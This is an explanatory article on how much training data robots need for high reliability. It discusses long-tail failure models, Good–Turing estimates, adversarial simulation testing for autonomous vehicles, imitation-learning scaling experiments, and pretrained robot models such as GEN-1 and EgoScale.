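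Paxton's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* gives an example of the slow climb. The electronics company Xiaomi took about four months to raise a robot's success rate at inserting a self-tapping nut from 90.2% to 98%, which cut failures almost fivefold. If the model held with *s* = 2, another fivefold cut would take about 25 times as much experience as the robot had gathered by then. Engineers can improve faster by recording demonstrations for the particular failures they see, but only after those failures have appeared.

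### What one failure teaches about others

The model's most pessimistic assumption is that fixing one kind of failure does nothing for the rest. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* defends this assumption by arguing that spaces with many dimensions have exponentially many corners, so there are exponentially many corner cases, each different in kind. By Paxton's count, describing a two-armed robot on wheels and a single object takes at least 24 numbers, and trying ten values of each would require 10^24 samples. With ten objects the total is 10^78, close to the number of atoms in the known universe. No robot could try all these combinations, so any robot that works at all must be applying what it learned from some of them to others.

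Suppose that each event the robot meets also teaches it to handle nine similar ones that are about equally rare. In the model, this has the same effect as multiplying *T* by ten. The robot reaches any given failure rate with a tenth of the data, but cutting that rate by another factor of ten still takes 100 times as much data at *s* = 2. If the robot also needs ten examples of each oddity before handling it correctly, it needs ten times the data, which cancels the gain. Paxton thinks current methods often do need a lot of data on a particular corner case.

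The exponent improves only if the robot generalizes better as it gains experience. If the number of related events that one example covers grew in proportion to *T*, then at *s* = 2 the failure rate would fall as 1/*T*, and cutting it tenfold would take 10 times the data instead of 100. People seem to learn somewhat like this, since an experienced cook needs less time with an unfamiliar pan than a beginner does.

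Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied a version of this question with artificial data. They built their examples from layers of rules, some of them rare, so that a network could reuse each rule it learned in many examples. When the network had to label a whole example, the shared structure determined how much data it needed before steady improvement began, but the rare rules still set the exponent. When it had to predict the next symbol in a sequence, the shared structure set the long-run exponent, and the rarity of the rules didn't affect it. It isn't obvious which case robots resemble, because a policy trained on demonstrations learns to predict the next movement, but its owner judges it by whether it finishes tasks.

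Generalist reports one sign of useful transfer. When someone knocks a washer out of GEN-1's grip while it is sorting car parts, the robot may set the washer down and grasp it again, push it partway into its slot for leverage, or bring in its other hand. Generalist says these responses are well outside the training data, but it doesn't report how often they succeed, which is the number the model would need.

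### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer can learn about the unseen part of the tail from a log of past events. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out while breaking German codes during the Second World War, approximates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once divided by the total number of events.

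Suppose a fleet of cleaning robots logs 2,000 unusual events in 10,000 hours, and 300 kinds of event appear only once. The estimate is then that about 300/2,000, or 15%, of future unusual events will be of a kind the fleet has not encountered. Unusual events occur every five hours on average, so a new kind turns up about every 33 hours.

The method works because the number of kinds seen exactly once indicates how likely a new kind is to appear. If kind *k* has probability *p* per observation, it appears exactly once in *N* observations with probability *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1). Dividing by *N* gives *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1), the chance that the kind is absent from the first *N* − 1 observations and appears in the *N*th. Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that the *N*th observation is of a new kind, which Hutter calls the error of his memorising program.

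The estimate distinguishes Koopman's two imaginary cars, which a simple failure count can't do because both logs contain about 1,000 surprises. In the log with 100 kinds of surprise, almost no kind appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the log with 100,000 kinds, about 990 surprises appear once, so the estimate is 99%. Fixing everything in the second log would leave 99% of the danger in place, which agrees with Koopman's figure of 1.01 million miles between surprises.

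But the estimate depends on how people sort events into kinds. Grouping a cracked glass and a chipped plate as "damaged crockery" will produce fewer one-off events than counting them separately. The estimate also assumes that the log is a random sample of the conditions in which the robot will work, so a log from Californian offices would be of little use for predicting failures in Mumbai flats.

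### Why variety cannot be extrapolated in a straight line

Figure says that each 1,000 hours of its Index dataset, the largest reported collection of human video, contains 373 unique tasks, 1,146 unique objects and 116 unique environments. If that rate held at the reported intake of 43,200 hours a day, the dataset would gain about 16,000 new tasks every day and 5.9 million in a year. There can't be that many household chores, even for a classifier with a loose definition of a unique task.

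Later hours repeat what earlier hours contained. In the tail model, the number of kinds met after *T* hours grows in proportion to *T*^(1/*s*), because that is where the boundary *K* lies. If tasks follow such a distribution and the first 1,000 hours contain 373 of them, a million hours would contain:

| Assumption | Different tasks in a million hours |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 373,000 |
| *s* = 1.5 | 37,300 |
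| *s* = 2 | 11,800 |
| *s* = 3 | 3,730 |

All four rows start from the same published number, so that number alone isn't enough to choose between them. At *s* = 2, the last 1,000 of those million hours would add about six new tasks. The number of environments may grow differently, since nearly every new contributor films a home that no one has filmed before. It should depend more on how many people film than on how many hours each person uploads.

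Figure could settle part of the question by publishing the same counts at 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. A Good–Turing estimate from the finished dataset would be unreliable, because the company discards clips that are too similar to ones it already has and uses quotas to balance the tasks. This probably makes the data better for training, but it also removes the repetitions that the estimate depends on. Even a high count of chores would not show how many unusual, dangerous situations the recordings contain.

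### The curse of rarity

The tail model assumes that a robot learns from a rare event as soon as it meets one. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that neural networks often can't. Training adjusts a network by averaging the corrections from many examples. If only one moment in a million is dangerous, nearly all the corrections come from ordinary driving, and the average barely reflects the dangerous moment. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

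They state this as a theorem. Suppose that ordinary moments contribute nothing, on average, to the correction the network needs, and that individual corrections are about the same size in ordinary and dangerous moments. If dangerous moments make up a share ρ of the data, the variance of the estimated correction is at least 1/ρ times what it would be without the ordinary moments. If one moment in a million is dangerous, the network would need about a million times as much data for an equally precise correction. Existing methods for rebalancing datasets usually handle ratios up to about a thousand to one.

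The millionfold penalty is probably too pessimistic for a network that has already learned to drive. Liu and Feng say that their assumption about the size of the corrections fits best at the beginning of training, when the network's settings are random. Later, surprises should produce larger corrections than ordinary moments do, which makes the surprises easier to pick out. Engineers can also train on rare events separately once they have identified them, although Liu and Feng point out in a longer 2022 version of the paper that the network needs near misses, where the car did something right, as well as crashes.

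Liu and Feng suggest two other approaches. Models could generalize and reason better, as people do when they learn to drive in under a hundred hours, or cars could avoid dangerous situations by driving more cautiously and using sensors built into the road. Robot makers already rely heavily on a similar kind of caution. Paxton says the easiest way to get a high success rate is to constrain the task, for instance by fixing where the parts lie and what they look like. The robot then learns little that helps with the next job.

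### Testing on dangerous moments

Researchers can create dangerous moments in simulation when they are too rare to wait for. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated cars to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply, when it was most likely to expose a weakness. They trained these cars only on critical moments, which in one comparison meant discarding 99.3% of the recorded time steps. In that comparison, the same training method learned nothing useful when it kept them all.

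Testing a car among reckless drivers inflates its crash rate, so the researchers weight each crash to correct for this. If the simulation makes a sequence of moves 1,000 times more likely than it is in ordinary traffic, a crash that results from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Averaging the weighted crashes over all tests gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 300 adversarial tests and about 1 in 6 million tests in ordinary traffic. The weighted estimate agreed with the ordinary rate.

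Ordinary testing needed 190 million runs of 400 metres to measure the crash rate to within 30%, while the adversarial method needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The ordinary figure is consistent with the RAND formula, under which measuring a rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes. At one crash per 6.3 million runs, that means 190 million runs. For trips of 25 kilometres, the reduction was smaller, about 940-fold. It was largest, more than 100,000-fold, when a real Lincoln drove around two test tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. This took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with calculated totals of 25 million and 21 million for ordinary testing.

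The speed-up depends on an accurate model of ordinary traffic. Each weight compares how likely a move is in the test with how likely it is on real roads, so a model that makes sudden cut-ins ten times too rare will understate the rate of crashes they cause tenfold. The team built its model from large recordings of real driving, but even these contain few examples of the rarest behaviour. Also, the method can find only crashes that its simulator can produce. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but they left out weather and other hazards, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

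A version of this method for household robots would need a comparable record of ordinary life, including how often a child reaches across the table while someone is clearing it. It would also need a simulator that gets the physics of grasping right, since a wet glass slips for reasons that have little to do with how people behave. Even then, it would only test robots that already exist. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near misses their method generates could also help train safer cars, but they left that for later work.

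## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Calculations about rare failures depend on an assumption about how fast a robot improves with experience. Researchers can also measure the improvement by training the same kind of policy on increasing amounts of data, testing each version and fitting a formula to the results. A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power. Most experiments so far have found that data from new places and objects improves a policy more than additional data from the same ones, but the fitted formulas give very different estimates of how much data a reliable robot needs.

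### New places against more demonstrations

Most later work builds on or challenges an experiment by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They wanted a policy that could do a single task in any room, with any object of the right kind. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 test attempts on a real robot arm. Most of the evidence came from two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a capped bottle, tips it over a mug and sets the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forwards.

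For each task, the researchers recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in every place. They then trained 21 policies on data from between one and 32 of these places, varying the share of each place's demonstrations that they used. They tested every policy in eight places, with objects it had never encountered. A tester who didn't know which policy was running scored each step of the task from 0 to 3, and the total was scaled to between 0 and 1.

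| Places, each with its own object | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The gap between the policies' scores and a perfect score shrinks roughly as a power law. For the mouse task it is about 1.26 × *X*^−0.68, where *X* is the number of pairs, so each doubling removes a little over a third of the remaining gap. New places were harder for the policies than new objects. Policies trained on eight objects in one place scored about 0.8 on unfamiliar objects in both tasks, but those trained on one object in eight places scored 0.69 and 0.60 in unfamiliar places.

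Variety helps even when the number of demonstrations stays the same. About 114 demonstrations of pouring in a single place gave a score of 0.05, while the same number spread over 32 places gave 0.44. Scores from so few demonstrations are unstable, but the difference is large.

Recording more demonstrations of the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at 50 demonstrations per object-place pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. In a larger set, with four objects in each of 16 places, the pouring policy scored 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400. Performance on harder tasks may level off later. In *SuperSuit* (2026), which introduces an interface for recording demonstrations, a robot stacking crates succeeded in 0, 4, 8, 12 and 15 of 20 attempts after 10, 60, 110, 210 and 410 teleoperated demonstrations. Recording the largest set would take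 about 31 hours.

Lin and colleagues then tried the recipe of 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 35 and 36 of 40 attempts, respectively, in unfamiliar places. A policy that succeeds in 36 of 40 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%. Results also varied by room. The pouring policy succeeded every time in four of the test rooms but in only two of five attempts in another.

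The recipe also relies on an image network pretrained on a large collection of pictures. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on the pouring demonstrations, the score dropped from 0.90 to 0.03. Replacing a small version of the pretrained network with a large one raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90 with no new data. Based on the fitted line for pouring, the same gain would otherwise require demonstrations from roughly eight times as many places.

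The researchers used the mouse formula to predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, but left testing the prediction to future work. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is about 60,000 demonstrations for one simple job. The prediction is fragile because it comes from six points. Refitting the published scores reproduces 1,191, but fitting only the three largest sets gives about 175, because the gap to a perfect score shrank faster across those sets than the original formula predicts. Fitting the pouring scores gives about 3,200. The formula also has no term for errors that more data can't remove, because six points are too few to estimate one. Testers gave partial credit, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean a 99% success rate. In the final test, the pouring policy scored 0.92 and succeeded 85% of the time.

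### Variety in tasks, robots and demonstrators

Besides places and objects, demonstrations can vary in the task, the robot body and the person giving them. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied these three kinds of variation. The team pretrained a model on a million demonstrations from AgiBot, which employs several team members, and adapted it to four jobs, including folding shorts and making a sandwich.

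To test the effect of task variety, the researchers pretrained on three different tenths of the data. A tenth that sampled every task led to an average score of 0.46, compared with 0.36 for a tenth containing only the tasks most relevant to the four jobs and 0.33 for a tenth from a limited number of settings. The relevant tasks led to a lower score than the mixed sample even though 71% of their recordings showed the skills the jobs needed, compared with 59% in the mixed sample.

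The model's score improved slowly with more pretraining data. It was 0.28 with no pretraining, 0.47 after 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 after 250,000 and 0.58 after a million. The fitted exponent is −0.08, so halving the shortfall would take about 5,800 times as much data. The model without pretraining has no pretraining data to plot, so Shi and colleagues used the number of adaptation demonstrations for that point instead. Without that point, the exponent is about −0.10, and halving the shortfall would still take roughly 1,000 times as much data.

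Extra demonstrations of the target job did much more. Between 15 and 120 demonstrations, the exponent was −0.67 for wiping a table and −0.36 for making a sandwich, so halving the shortfall took about three times the data for wiping and seven times for the sandwich. Once a broadly pretrained model exists, a developer who needs one job done well should therefore record demonstrations of that job. That doesn't help a developer who wants the robot to do thousands of jobs without recording each one.

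Skills can carry over from one type of robot to another, so each type may not need its own enormous dataset. Shi and colleagues compared a version of a model trained on pooled data from 22 types of robot with one trained only on data from AgiBot's single type. They adapted both to a simulated arm that appeared in the pooled data but not in AgiBot's. The pooled version did slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two were level at 250, and the single-robot version was ahead beyond that. On a real robot, the single-robot version scored 0.43 on average and the pooled version 0.38, a difference close to the margin of error. The comparison can't separate the effect of the number of robot types from that of the quality of the recordings.

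Variety among demonstrators hurt performance. Two operators may move a gripper along the same path at different speeds, so the training data pairs the same image with two different actions. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the typical speed in each situation and rescaled the recordings to match. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. On two tasks, training on 60 rescaled demonstrations also worked better than training on 120 ordinary ones. The method wouldn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

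Recording every combination of conditions is impractical, so other researchers have tried to find out which conditions matter most. *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation* (Saxena, Bronars and colleagues, 2025) found in simulation that camera positions and the arrangement of objects were crucial, and tests on real robots supported this. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) proposes estimating a separate scaling curve for each factor, such as camera position, table height or clutter, to decide what to record next.

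### New kinds of object

Lin and colleagues tested a mouse policy on other mice, while Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, tested policies on kinds of object that were missing from the training data. In their system, a detection program finds the requested item and draws a box around it in the camera image, and the policy learns to handle whatever is in the box without needing to know what it is.

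In one study, researchers recorded 1,600 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as throwing away rubbish and fetching a drink, with 16 kinds of object per task. For two of the tasks, they trained 76 policies on between one and 16 kinds and tested each on 16 unfamiliar kinds, with 30 attempts per kind. Policies trained on more kinds performed better across the whole range and needed fewer demonstrations of each kind. With 16 kinds, success rates across the four tasks ranged from 87% to 92%.

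A power law fitted these results worse than other curves. For rubbish disposal, it explained 94.4% of the variation in the shortfall, compared with 98.4% for a curve that levels off above zero and 99.4% for an exponential. If the shortfall levels off above zero, practising on more kinds of object will never make the robot reliable. The range from one to 16 kinds is too narrow to show which curve is right. Even if the power law is right, its exponent for rubbish disposal could be anywhere from −0.53 to −0.99, so cutting the shortfall tenfold could take anywhere from 10 to 77 times as many kinds.

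### Repeated data

Robot developers have so little data that they train on the same recordings many times. *Mind to Hand* (2025), the technical report on Lumo-1, a model from the robot maker Astribot, estimates how much this repetition helps. Based on its published settings, the last main stage of training went through 16.2 million recorded frames about eleven times.

The team borrowed a formula from research on language models:

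*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

Here *U* is the amount of unique data, *R* is the number of repeats and *R*\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. *D*′ is the amount of fresh data that would have the same effect. For example, if *R*\* were 5, ten repeats would be worth 4.3 fresh copies of the dataset, and no number of repeats would be worth more than five. The model's prediction error falls towards a floor as a power of *D*′.

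The formula closely matched the errors the team measured. But repeats did not prepare the model for changes in lighting and viewpoint. When the team altered these in the test images, a model trained only on the original recordings did poorly, while one also trained on altered copies did better. The team measured errors on recordings, so the curves don't show how often the robot would finish a job.

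### The price of precision

In a factory the place and the parts stay much the same, and the difficulty lies in the tolerances. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how the data a robot needs grows as tolerances tighten. They used a simulated arm and three tasks:

- pushing a square peg into a hole, with a clearance of 4 to 10 mm
- stacking slender blocks, with a base whose half-width was 4 to 10 mm
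- rolling a ball through a target with a radius of 35 to 200 mm

Scripted programs that knew every object's exact position demonstrated the peg and block tasks, and a policy trained by trial and error demonstrated the ball task. Xu and colleagues trained more than 100 policies on different numbers of successful demonstrations, such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and tested each policy in batches of 100 attempts.

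They fitted two formulas to the results. At a fixed tolerance, the failure rate follows a power law:

log(1 − SR) = *a* log *N* + *b*

SR is the success rate, *N* is the number of demonstrations, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The value of *a* is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the less each extra demonstration helps. At a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations depends on the tolerance:

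log *N* = *m*/(*P* − *c*) + *n*

*P* is the tolerance in millimetres, *m* and *n* are constants, and *c* is the finest tolerance the system can reach. For the peg, *c* is 2.35 mm. The fraction 1/(*P* − *c*) is 0.13 at a clearance of 10 mm, 0.61 at 4 mm and 6.7 at 2.5 mm. The logarithm of *N* grows in proportion to this fraction, so *N* rises without limit as the clearance approaches 2.35 mm, and no number of demonstrations would be enough below that.

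The limit depends on the whole system, and Xu and colleagues moved it by changing one part at a time.

| Peg insertion set-up | Limit *c* |
|---|---|
| Standard: wrist camera, cautious demonstrator, varied scenes | 2.35 mm |
| No wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrator | 1.27 mm |
| Less varied scenes | 1.00 mm |

The wrist camera moves with the gripper and films the peg and the hole from close up. In the fixed camera's image, a misalignment of a millimetre or two is tiny, so the policy has little information about which way to correct. More demonstrations from the same camera do not supply the missing detail. A clearance of 4 mm is 1.65 mm above the limit for the standard set-up, but only 0.15 mm above the limit for the set-up without a wrist camera.

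More surprisingly, the demonstration program that failed more often was the better one for training. The cautious program made two extra alignment moves at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm clearance. The direct program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successes. The cautious demonstrations contain near-identical images followed by different movements, sometimes another adjustment and sometimes a push, so the image doesn't determine which movement the policy should make. The direct demonstrations are unambiguous.

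Making the scenes less varied also lowered the limit, because the policy had less to learn. A developer who wants a robot to work anywhere loses some of this advantage.

### From 90% towards 99.9%

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has to cut its failures tenfold to reach 99%, and tenfold again to reach 99.9%. Under the first formula, each tenfold cut multiplies the number of demonstrations by 10^(1/|*a*|), whatever the value of *b*. For the peg, the fitted exponents give:

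| Clearance | *a* | Data to go from 90% to 99% | Data to go from 90% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 24 times as much | 600 times |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 53 times | 2,800 times |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 110 times | 12,000 times |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 720 times | 520,000 times |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 180,000 times | 34 billion times |

A company with a simulator could conceivably produce the amount of data in the top row, though it would be expensive. The amount in the bottom row is so large that, in practice, more demonstrations of the same kind will not produce a reliable robot. Stacking blocks was harder still. At the tightest tolerance, *a* was −0.06, and a tenfold cut would take about 46 quadrillion times as much data.

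These multipliers are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest training set was ten times the size of the smallest. Even the easiest tenfold cut takes 24 times the data. The multipliers are also very sensitive to small errors in *a*. If the true exponent at 4 mm were −0.25 instead of −0.19, a tenfold cut would take 10,000 times the data instead of 180,000. Xu and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of tolerance and dataset size, so they could not measure how much *a* would vary between training runs. They also reported the average of the three best test results during each run, which gives somewhat higher success rates than choosing a policy without seeing its test results.

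The second formula has weaker support than its near-perfect fits suggest. Xu and colleagues fitted it to points taken from the first formula's fitted lines, some of them extrapolated, so the fits partly test one formula against the other. The two sets of published constants also imply different totals for the same target, so only the ratios in the table are worth using.

All the experiments ran in simulation and used one learning method, Diffusion Policy, which starts from random movements and refines them step by step. A different method or model could change the exponents. In the ball task, success showed no clear relation to the amount of data with a small network, and the pattern appeared only with a larger one. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* also finds power laws in imitation learning, with coefficients that depend heavily on details of the set-up, such as how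 the data is converted into tokens.

A developer who needs 99.9% reliability can also use methods that these experiments leave out, including human corrections and practice by trial and error. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe a policy before deployment, or the extra computing it does during one attempt, and not a robot that keeps turning new experience into skills it can reuse. The table is best read as an estimate of the data needed to reach high reliability by imitation alone, and it suggests that buying more hours of demonstrations is a poor way to get there.

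### Why a low prediction error can mislead

Testing on robots is slow, so many researchers instead measure prediction error on demonstrations the policy has not trained on. This error is the average squared difference that training reduces. *Mind to Hand* used a measure of this kind for repeated data, and Generalist used one for the scaling law of its earlier model, GEN-0.

Prediction error sometimes tracks how well a robot performs. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of places and objects for pouring, the error fell steadily as the robot's score rose, with a correlation of −0.98. When they increased only the number of objects, the error went up at 16 objects and the correlation weakened to −0.73. The error was most misleading when they compared two ways of adapting the image network. Adjusting only a small set of added parameters gave an error of 0.0049 and a score of 0.72, while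 adjusting the whole network gave a higher error, 0.006, but a much better score, 0.90. Xu and colleagues also found that the error did not reliably track success and counted successes instead.

One cause is that there are often several right ways to do a job. Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and its target, and half the operators steer 10 cm to the left of it and half 10 cm to the right. A policy that always goes straight ahead knocks over the mug, but it is 10 cm off every time, so its average squared error is 100 cm². A policy that picks a side at random avoids the mug but has twice the error, 200 cm², because it matches the operator half the time and is 20 cm off the other half.

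The average also weights every moment equally. In a ten-second pick-up recorded thirty times a second, the half-second in which the fingers close accounts for 15 of 300 moments. If a policy improves slightly on the other 285 and gets worse on those 15, its average error can fall even though it drops more objects.

Prediction error doesn't measure how well a policy recovers from its own mistakes, because skilled operators' recordings rarely show the positions those mistakes lead to. Lin and colleagues still find prediction error useful for quickly spotting policies with obvious faults.

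## Models trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of human activity

Robot companies have trained models on far more data than the controlled experiments used, and most of it records people at work rather than robots. After this pretraining, a robot can learn a simple new task from an hour or less of its own data. It is much less clear how many hours would make the robot reliable, because companies report success rates for a few chosen tasks and often leave out the numbers behind their scaling laws.

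### GEN-0 and its scaling law

Generalist released three models in nine months. The company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes the first. GEN-0 trained on 270,000 hours (almost 31 years) of recorded manipulation from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. People made the recordings with low-cost wearable devices. The training system can process 6.85 years of recordings in a day, so one full pass through the data would take four and a half days.

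To measure the value of the data, Generalist pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of it and adapted each version to 16 sets of tasks. It then measured how well each one predicted the next movement in recordings it had not trained on. The error followed a power law:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^α

*D* is the amount of pretraining data, counted in recorded movement sequences, and *D*_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Ten times as much data divides the error by 10^α. Generalist uses the formula to estimate how much data a customer's job would need, but it didn't state α, so outsiders can't do the same. Halving the error would take four times the data if α were 0.5, and about a thousand times the data if α were 0.1.

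The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies the error will shrink towards zero. People do the same job in different ways, and even a perfect policy can't predict which way a particular person will choose.

Model size also mattered. A 1-billion-parameter version stopped improving early in pretraining, while the 6- and 7-billion-parameter versions kept improving. Estimates of how many hours of data a robot needs therefore hold only if the model is large enough to learn from that much data.

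In blind tests on real robots, more pretraining raised success rates when the company adapted the model with only 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining with more than 550 hours of task data.

Generalist also concluded that the quality and variety of data matter more than the volume. Its published comparison is weak evidence for this, because the eight pretraining mixes had prediction errors within 5% of one another on each group of tasks, and Generalist didn't say how many hours each mix contained.

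### GEN-1 and the jump to 99%

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with half a million hours of pretraining data, or 57 years. None of it came from robots. For each new task, Generalist then used about one hour of robot data, which had to teach the model both the task and the robot's body. The company published comparisons for three of the tasks on which GEN-1 reached 99%:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
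|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that human recordings are valuable, because the untrained model was a version of GEN-0 that had not been pretrained.

The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to explain because the two models differ in how Generalist pretrained them, adapted them to tasks and ran them on the robot. For GEN-1, Generalist also added human guidance and reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trying a task and learning from the results. The company says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model.

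More data probably accounts for only a small part of this second gain. Failures fell from 36% to 1%, while the data grew 1.85-fold. In the mouse-placement and peg-insertion experiments, the steepest exponents were around −0.7, and at that rate 1.85 times the data would cut failures by a factor of only about 1.5. Those exponents describe demonstrations of the task itself, so pretraining data could behave differently, but its effect would have to be far stronger to explain a 36-fold cut.

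GEN-1 also folds boxes 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0 and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Generalist attributes the speed partly to learning from experience, but doesn't say how much of the hour of robot data came from demonstrations and how much from the robot's own practice.

### GEN-1.5 and learning from one example

The third model, GEN-1.5, needs even less data for a new task. It keeps the last 30 seconds of images, movements and other sensor readings in memory. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), an operator can insert a 3- to 12-second recording of a task into that memory. Either a person using hand-held grippers or a robot can make the recording. The model then attempts the task immediately, without further training.

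On ten short tasks, GEN-1.5 averaged a 59% success rate after one such example. The tasks Generalist tried this way include opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. After ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), the average rose to 83%. These steps changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that it already had most of the skill.

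Teaching a pretrained robot a thousand tasks would take 1,000 hours of robot data at GEN-1's rate of an hour per task, or 83 hours at five minutes per task. Both are tiny compared with half a million hours of pretraining, so the number of tasks affects the total much less than it would if engineers had to teach each one from scratch.

But at an 83% success rate, the robot would complete a job of five such tasks without a mistake only 39% of the time (0.83^5). Generalist says skills learned from a single example are more brittle than those learned through further training. It doesn't report how success improves beyond five minutes of data, so GEN-1.5 might need ten minutes or ten hours to reach 99% on these tasks. GEN-1's hour of data is a poor guide because it applies to other tasks and GEN-1 also benefited from reinforcement learning.

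The results also don't show how reliably the model handles rare situations. Generalist describes GEN-1.5 removing a sheet of paper that covered a bowl, and using a banana as a brush when someone handed it one. Robots need to improvise like this when something unusual happens, but the company doesn't report how often it works. Improvising can also cause failures. A model that had learned only to put a block in a bowl sometimes started sorting blocks by colour, which a customer might not want.

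Generalist has been pretraining GEN-1.5 for more than eight months and says that every measure it tracks has kept improving. It doesn't say how many hours of data it has used, so nobody outside the company can plot the model on a scaling curve.

### EgoScale's numbers

Nvidia has published more of its figures. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, mostly from ordinary homes, shops and workplaces, and used software to estimate the positions of the wrists and fingers. It then adapted the model to five tasks on a robot whose hands each have 22 independently moving joints, usually with 100 robot demonstrations per task. The tasks included sliding a single card off a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

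As pretraining grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average score on the real robot rose from 0.30 to 0.71, on a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks. The error in predicting human hand movements followed this formula almost perfectly across five dataset sizes:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

Zheng and colleagues define *D* as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula works if *D* is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then.

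The human video alone was not enough for the model to learn a new task from one robot demonstration. The team therefore also recorded people and the robot doing 344 kinds of tabletop task with the same camera positions. This matched set contained about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. After training on it, the model learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and scored 0.88. It scored 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles, with the same number of demonstrations for each of three bottles. Versions trained without the large-scale pretraining or without the matched data failed. The shirt task was less new to the model than it may seem, because the matched data already included other kinds of folding.

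### How human data substitutes for robot data

Generalist and Nvidia both measured prediction error, which can be a poor guide to whether a robot will complete a task. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) counted successful attempts. They pretrained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of human recordings, then gave each model 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, all in one plain setting. They tested the models in that setting, with new backgrounds, and with the background, lighting, clutter and table height all changed at once.

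| Human pretraining | Success with new backgrounds | Success with everything varied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Pretraining made almost no difference in the original setting, where success stayed between 87% and 89%. When conditions changed, success rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in pretraining hours. With everything varied, it rose about eight points per tenfold increase between 100 and 50,000 hours. If that pace continued, getting from 43% to 90% would take more than 40 billion hours of human recordings.

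Nobody would try to reach 90% that way, because a modest amount of more relevant data helps more. Ma and colleagues also pretrained a version on both robot and human data and gave it a picture of the desired result. After adaptation, it succeeded on 84.6% of the varied tests, compared with 68.9% for their best model pretrained only on human data.

Human data can also reduce the number of robot demonstrations a developer needs. In one comparison with new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human data and trained on 25 robot demonstrations per task succeeded 42.0% of the time, while one with 500 hours and 50 demonstrations succeeded 37.9% of the time.

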